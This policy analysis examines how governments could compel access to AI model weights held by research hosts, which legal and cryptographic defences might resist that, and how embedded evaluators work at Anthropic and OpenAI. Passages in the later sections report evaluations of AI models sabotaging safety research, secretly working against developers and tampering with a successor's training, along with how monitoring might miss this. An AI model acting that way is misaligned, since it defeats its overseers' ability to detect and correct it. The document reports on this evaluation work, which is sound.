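Title I lets the president compel a company to put a government order ahead of its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits.

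Title VII lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, since rescinded, that required AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests, who held their model weights, and how they protected those weights. The order did not require companies to hand over copies of the weights.

The table lists both sides' likely arguments about each demand. Rozenshtein discusses most of them, but the row on copying weights applies the same reasoning to a case that Hegseth's threat did not cover.

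| Demand | Government's argument | Developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Title I plainly allows it | Little to say |
| Drop the contractual limits | The model is the same and only the terms change | The limits are part of the product, and nobody can buy Claude without them |
| Retrain the model | The Act covers developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and forcing the company to make it may violate free speech |
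| Hand over the weights | The president may allocate "materials", which the Act defines broadly | The company sells answers and has never sold the weights |
| Report on the weights | Title VII allows it, as in 2023 | Reporting on a file does not mean surrendering it |

Much depends on whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already sell, as some agencies think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have to state such a power clearly, and it hasn't. Commerce Department rules let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government on contractual limits, but that forced retraining is harder to justify.

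He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on a much weaker law, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger legal position.

The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The expiry suggests that Congress did not mean the remaining powers to cover outright seizure, which helps a developer that wants to keep its weights. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The government could still try to take weights under other laws, but it might owe compensation.

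A host is more exposed than a developer in one respect, because it exists to run experiments for outsiders. A government that demanded the next six months of machine time would be asking for a service the host already supplies, so the priority power would probably cover the demand. The Act also protects anyone who obeys an order under it from claims for damages, so the developer could not easily sue the host for breaking their agreement.

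The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 but appears to still be in force. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law, signed on 2 September, funds the government until 11 December. The bill text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in August has a section extending the Act. The sections around it extend other programmes to 11 December, so the Act probably runs to the same date. The administration was evidently still using it on 8 October, when it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act's financing powers, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

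A host should not count on the Act lapsing. Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. When it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but companies still had to carry out existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by August. The new limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force.

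### The June order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The order lasted 19 days, while the February dispute went on for months in two courts.

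The same kind of order could stop research on a deposited model. A government is most likely to stop a model when it believes the model is dangerous, which is also when independent researchers would most want to examine it. An order against exports might still let American citizens work at an American host, but an order against all use would stop everyone.

The deposit agreement can limit the damage from a suspension. It could require the host to seal the weights instead of deleting them, keep the researchers' saved work, and extend the deposit by the time lost. The developer could also ask the government in advance to exempt safety research from any withdrawal. An exemption would be easier to get for a site with strict limits on outgoing data than for a product with millions of users.

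### Who could be ordered, and who could refuse

| Host | Whom a government can order | Would the developer know? | Who could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government laboratory | The laboratory's managers, by ordinary instruction | Only if the agreement requires notice and secrecy rules permit it | Hardly anyone; the developer could sue afterwards |
| Private US university | The university or the developer, under a law or court order | Probably, unless the order is secret | The university, if it can afford the fight |
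| British university | The university by Britain; the developer by the United States | Perhaps not | The university, partly through secret proceedings |
| International organisation | The developer by its home country; the host mainly through its member states | Probably | The organisation, if its immunity holds |

The government doesn't need the Defense Production Act to use a model held at one of its own laboratories, such as the copies of OpenAI's models at Los Alamos, because it already controls the building and can tell its contractor what to run. The main obstacle would be the deposit agreement, and to enforce it the developer might have to prove a breach that took place on a classified network.

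A private university could refuse an unlawful demand and go to court, as Anthropic did. But universities depend on the government in ways that AI companies do not. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected a list of demands. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but few universities could have gone without the money for five months. The National Deep Inference Fabric depends on a federal grant to exist. Similarly, Baker says the mere possibility of an order under the Defense Production Act can be enough to get agreement.

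A host also has less reason than the developer to fight a government demand. Anthropic was defending its reputation and its largest product, while a university would be defending another organisation's property. The developer could give the host a stronger reason by promising to pay its legal costs.

None of these hosts protects the model from the developer's own government, because the developer keeps the original and the government can give the developer orders, as Hegseth and the Commerce Department did. A deposit also gives the government a second organisation to pressure. That organisation may be poorer and more obedient than the developer, and the government could use its copy without the developer's help.

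### Hosts abroad

Moving the copy to another country does not remove it from American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud and communications companies must hand over customers' data in response to a valid US order, even if they store it abroad. A British university that kept deposited weights on Amazon's servers in London could therefore lose control of them if a US order made Amazon hand them over. However, investigators generally need a warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to get the contents of a customer's files, and the Act does not let them make anyone run or retrain a model.

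Even if the university uses its own machines, US courts can order the developer to produce documents under its control. Many courts consider a document to be under a company's control if the company has a legal right to obtain it on demand. A clause letting the developer recall the weights at any time could therefore help a US court reach the foreign copy.

The host country's government has powers of its own. A technical capability notice under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act can require a telecommunications operator to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The Act defines operators broadly, and a research host that serves users online might qualify. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice, demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers and challenged the notice.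 In April the tribunal hearing the challenge rejected the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret.

American officials announced in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand, but news reports in October described a new notice covering only British users. The recipient of a notice normally may not reveal it, so a developer might learn only from a newspaper that a British host had received one. Apple could respond by withdrawing a feature, but a host that already has the weights has no equally simple response, since it may not be free to delete them.

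China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep it secret. Scholars disagree about how far this obligation extends in practice, but a Chinese university would have little chance of contesting a demand in an independent court. No American developer is likely to deposit weights there. The law matters more for an international host, whose members might include China, and for Chinese developers who want foreigners to examine their closed models. (A Chinese company considering an American host would have similar worries about American law.)

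### Export rules on weights and visitors

The weights also have to get to the foreign host lawfully. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted open weights and made exceptions for organisations based in a short list of allied countries, so a deposit in London would have been much easier than one in Delhi. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order shows that the department could still use export controls on AI models without that rule.

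American export law still applies to controlled goods and technology after they leave the country. A licence to deposit weights in Canada might not allow the Canadian host to send them to a partner in France. A foreign host that ignored the licence's conditions could be placed on a trade blacklist, which would make it harder to buy American processors.

Showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher can count as an export even inside the United States, so universities often rely on an exemption for research they intend to publish. The exemption covers the results but not confidential material a company supplies for the work, so it would not cover deposited weights.

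A host would already want to stop researchers from reading the weights, and doing so also helps with export controls. If visitors take away only scores, charts and probes, the host can argue that it has released research results and not the controlled technology. The argument is weaker if visitors can read every layer's activations, since these can reveal weights. A host that plans to give foreigners this access should ask the Commerce Department for a ruling before the weights arrive.

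### Which defences would hold

Splitting the key that decrypts the weights is the best technical defence. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number s, and each share is a point on the line

f(x) = s + ax

where a is a random number and all the arithmetic wraps round at some large prime. Suppose, with tiny numbers, that s is 7, a is 3 and the arithmetic wraps round at 11. The shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are then 10, 2 and 5. Someone with only the first share knows nothing about s, because a line can run through that point from any starting value. Two shares fix the line. The difference between 2 and 10 gives a slope of −8, which equals 3 after wrapping round, and 10 − 3 gives back the key, 7.

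A developer in California, a host in London and a trustee in Zurich could each hold one share, so that no single government could force the handover of two. If the host were American, the American government could obtain two shares. The parties could then require all three to use the deposited copy, but losing any one share would make the copy useless.

The split key protects the model only while it is switched off. While researchers are using the model, the machine has the complete key in memory, and a government could order the host to leave the machine running. A trusted execution environment would help, but a state that controls the building has time to attack the hardware. If the state also has power over the developer, it can order the developer to approve a new program.

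The developer could also insist on renewing the key every week, so that it could shut the model off by not renewing if the host misused it. Pentagon officials feared Anthropic had this kind of remote off switch. But the developer could use it to end an embarrassing study, and a government could order the developer to stop renewing the key. Researchers would be better protected if an independent trustee decided each week, under published rules, whether to renew the key.

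**Deletion rights** tend to fail when a developer needs them most. Once a host has received a court order for the weights, destroying them could be a crime. The developer also cannot easily confirm deletion, especially on a classified network. It is safer for the contract to require the host to destroy each model on a fixed date. The host can then delete the model before anyone asks for it, and will have nothing to hand over if an order comes later.

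Treaty immunity could offer stronger protection. The United Nations' property and archives are immune from search and seizure under a 1946 convention, and other international organisations have similar agreements with the countries where they are based. But a new host would have to negotiate its own agreement, and governments may not want to give immunity to an organisation holding models that can break into computer networks. In the United States, a 1945 law lets the president withdraw an organisation's immunity if it rests on that law alone. An agreement approved by Congress would be harder to undo. Immunity would also cover only the host, so the developer's government could still forbid the company to deliver a new version.

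The least burdensome safeguard is a notice clause, in which the host promises to tell the developer about any government demand, to challenge doubtful ones, and to hand over no more than the law requires. It would help somewhat against an ordinary American subpoena, because the developer could go to court before the host complied. It is worthless against an order that forbids disclosure, like a British capability notice.

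Monitoring could fill part of that gap, but measuring the data leaving the site would not reveal a government's use of the model on the premises. The developer would also need a tamper-resistant record of how long the model had run and under which approved programs. If the researchers' schedule accounted for 300 hours in a month but the processors had worked for 500, the developer would know to ask about the other 200.

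### The case for allowing lawful access

Many people would object to building a host that governments cannot reach. Hegseth held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military operates, and that a supplier should have no veto. Anthropic partly agrees. Amodei acknowledged in his statement of 26 February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. A university committee or a foreign trustee has even less claim to make those decisions than the company does.

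Governments also have good reasons to use a deposited model. If criminals were using a public model to attack hospitals, state investigators might need to study its internals that day. If a developer went bankrupt or hid a dangerous fault, a copy at a reliable host might be the only one available to examine. NNSA specialists already test whether models reveal nuclear secrets, which few outsiders could do safely. Many supporters of AI safety also want governments to have the power to stop a model, whether or not that power was used clumsily in June.

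The word "lawful" is a problem because, as Anthropic objected about surveillance, the law had not caught up with AI, so a use could be legal and still do great harm. A government with the weights on its own machine would also decide in practice whether it was following its restrictions, at least until somebody outside found out what it was doing. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules for military AI rather than leave them to a contract dispute or a production law from the 1950s.

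A deposit agreement could permit government safety tests on the same terms as other research, and require a court order or a specific law for any other government use. The host could publish the number of government demands it received each year, with a delay where secrecy required one. A government that wants a model for military work should negotiate its own copy with the developer, as the Energy Department did with OpenAI. It would then have less reason to want the researchers' copy, which would be older and slower and would run on a machine built to let very little out.

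## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: leaving the weights where they are

A developer that doesn't want to send its weights to a host can bring the researchers to the weights. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, a practice known as embedding. Embedding creates no second copy of the weights for thieves to steal or a government to take over. But the developer still decides who comes in, what they see and how long they stay.

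### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

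Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from METR, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It withholds the architecture because METR also works with its competitors, which would make a leak damaging, and because the architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. However, the architecture nearly always matters to interpretability research.

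Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier receive only what they need to answer a narrow question and must get approval before publishing. Those in the upper two tiers can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Anthropic can still make METR remove information in categories set in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR can tell the public how much access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified.

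The six are also walled off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means even METR's other researchers cannot use what the team has learned.

### What inside access changed in METR's findings

METR was already working inside Anthropic when the company announced the new terms. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

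Readers of the published report have little chance to check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, not only the fixed categories in its October announcement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

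Ajeya Cotra had warned about this kind of outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. When a field has no settled method, experts need to see the evidence to tell whether other experts interpreted it well.

Even so, three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that non-public information can change an evaluator's conclusions.

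- In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the company's evidence inadequate to show it.
- In October, METR staff who had read the unredacted August report learned of past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. They came to think that two routes by which a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version implied. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.
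- In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

All three findings came from documents and company data. Full access to the weights at a host would not have revealed the survey error or how Anthropic's monitoring performed. By contrast, the white-box studies that Charnock and colleagues collected in January 2026 exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary tests of the models had missed. An evaluator mostly needs a company's records to judge whether it manages its models safely, but needs a model's internals to learn why it behaves as it does.

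### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on the groups' own announcements. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

| Assessor | Task | Main access |
|---|---|---|
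| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
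| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |

Goodfire appears to be the only one of the four whose stated job is to analyse model internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The case therefore shows that a developer will let outsiders study the internals of its newest models, but it doesn't yet show that one will allow this when the research is mainly for the public.

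The other groups have more freedom to report, within limits. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

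Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each person and decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and received. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls this access "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, and Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements fall short.

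Both developers can also affect when the public learns of a problem. In the principles it published in September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is reasonable when the finding is a working attack on a public model, but it mostly helps the company when the finding is about the company's conduct.

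### The OpenMined enclave trial

Embedded evaluators usually run their tests on the developer's machines, where the developer may be able to read the questions. The developer could then train a later model on them or recognise the test next time. A government institute that writes questions about biological weapons has another reason to keep them private.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried another approach with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. They combined the model and the test data inside a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. In such a test, the two sides first agree which program will run there and which results it may release. After both have checked the enclave's attestation, the developer sends its encrypted model and the institute its encrypted questions. Only the agreed results come out, which keeps the weights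 hidden from the institute and the questions hidden from the developer.

The trial used the open model GPT-2 and public test data, so neither side put a real secret at risk. The largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion weights and fits easily on one processor. A trillion-weight model is more than 600 times that size and would also need protected links between many processors, so test times on GPT-2 are a poor basis for estimating test times on a current Claude model.

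Someone also has to house the enclave's hardware, and whoever does could tamper with it. So either the evaluator has to trust the developer with its questions, or the developer has to trust the evaluator with its weights. A cloud company could house the hardware for both, but it would then have physical access to the machine holding the questions and the weights.

The method suits a fixed test much better than exploratory research, because a researcher would need the developer's agreement for every change to the program.

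### Embedding, enclaves and deposits compared

| | Embedded evaluators | Enclave test | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of the weights | None | None if the developer houses the machine; otherwise a temporary one | At least one, possibly for years |
| Researchers | Small teams that the developer accepts | Any group that can agree a program with the developer | Potentially hundreds, whom the host vets |
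| Choice of questions | The evaluator's, within an agreed scope | The evaluator's, but the developer approves the program | The researcher's, with the host's approval |
| Publication | The developer can redact and sometimes delay | Both sides agree the results in advance | A contract lists what must stay secret |
| Repeating an experiment | Needs the developer's consent | Needs the developer's consent | Open to anyone the host admits |
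| If the developer stops cooperating | Work stops | Work stops | Work continues on the models already deposited |

No neutral host for closed weights exists, so the deposit column describes what a good contract could achieve. A fair comparison has to allow for this, because the embedding column describes agreements that companies have signed.

Embedding evaluators inside the company leaves the weights in place, which avoids the theft risk that every extra site adds. The evaluators are still new insiders, and attackers may target their employers. METR (2026) reported that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in March and that attackers probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. But an evaluator's office holds notes and reports, and losing those would be far less serious than losing a model.

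Embedded evaluators can also study a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a host could not study from the weights. A host that received each model at release would also be too late to catch problems that arose during internal use.

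Comparing different companies' models also doesn't always require pooling their weights. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One evaluator could therefore examine four competitors' models without anyone putting the weights in one place. But METR was assessing the risks from AI agents inside the companies, and its access doesn't show that the four would let one outside group compare their models' activations.

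**The case for a deposit.** A host could admit many more people than the developers do. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about half a person-year of work, and Apollo's pilot will come to two person-years at most. If 200 academics (an invented number) each spent one day a week on a deposited model, they would do 40 person-years of work each year. Much of it would be less relevant to safety than METR's, but it would include questions that neither the developer nor a handful of evaluators had thought to ask.

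A neutral host could also let academics check each other's results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Goodfire reports a surprising pattern inside an OpenAI checkpoint, another group can examine that checkpoint only if OpenAI has kept it and lets them in. If a host held the checkpoint, a sceptic could rerun the experiment on it years later.

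Embedding also depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, since some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. These objections have some merit, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that it does not simply protect the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

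Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the developer. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work because the pooled or public fund Anthropic would prefer does not exist yet. A host that relied on a developer's money would have the same weakness and need the same kind of fund.

If a developer fell out with the host, researchers could keep using the versions already deposited for as long as the contract allowed, but the developer could refuse to deliver the next one, and within a year or so the host might have nothing current. Continued access to new models would require a legal duty whether the weights were deposited or stayed with the developer, and a law could just as well require developers to admit evaluators.

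Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If that access were guaranteed, a deposit would lose much of its advantage of lasting longer. The guarantee would do little for academics outside the chosen teams, because a company cannot give hundreds of visitors employee-like access without multiplying its insider risk.

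An embedded team could also make a deposit more trustworthy. It could check that the deposited file's hash matches that of the file on the developer's servers, and that the filters and hidden instructions are complete. If its contract allowed, it could also tell the host whether the company was relying on a newer, unreleased model. Developers would probably resist allowing that disclosure, since Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models.
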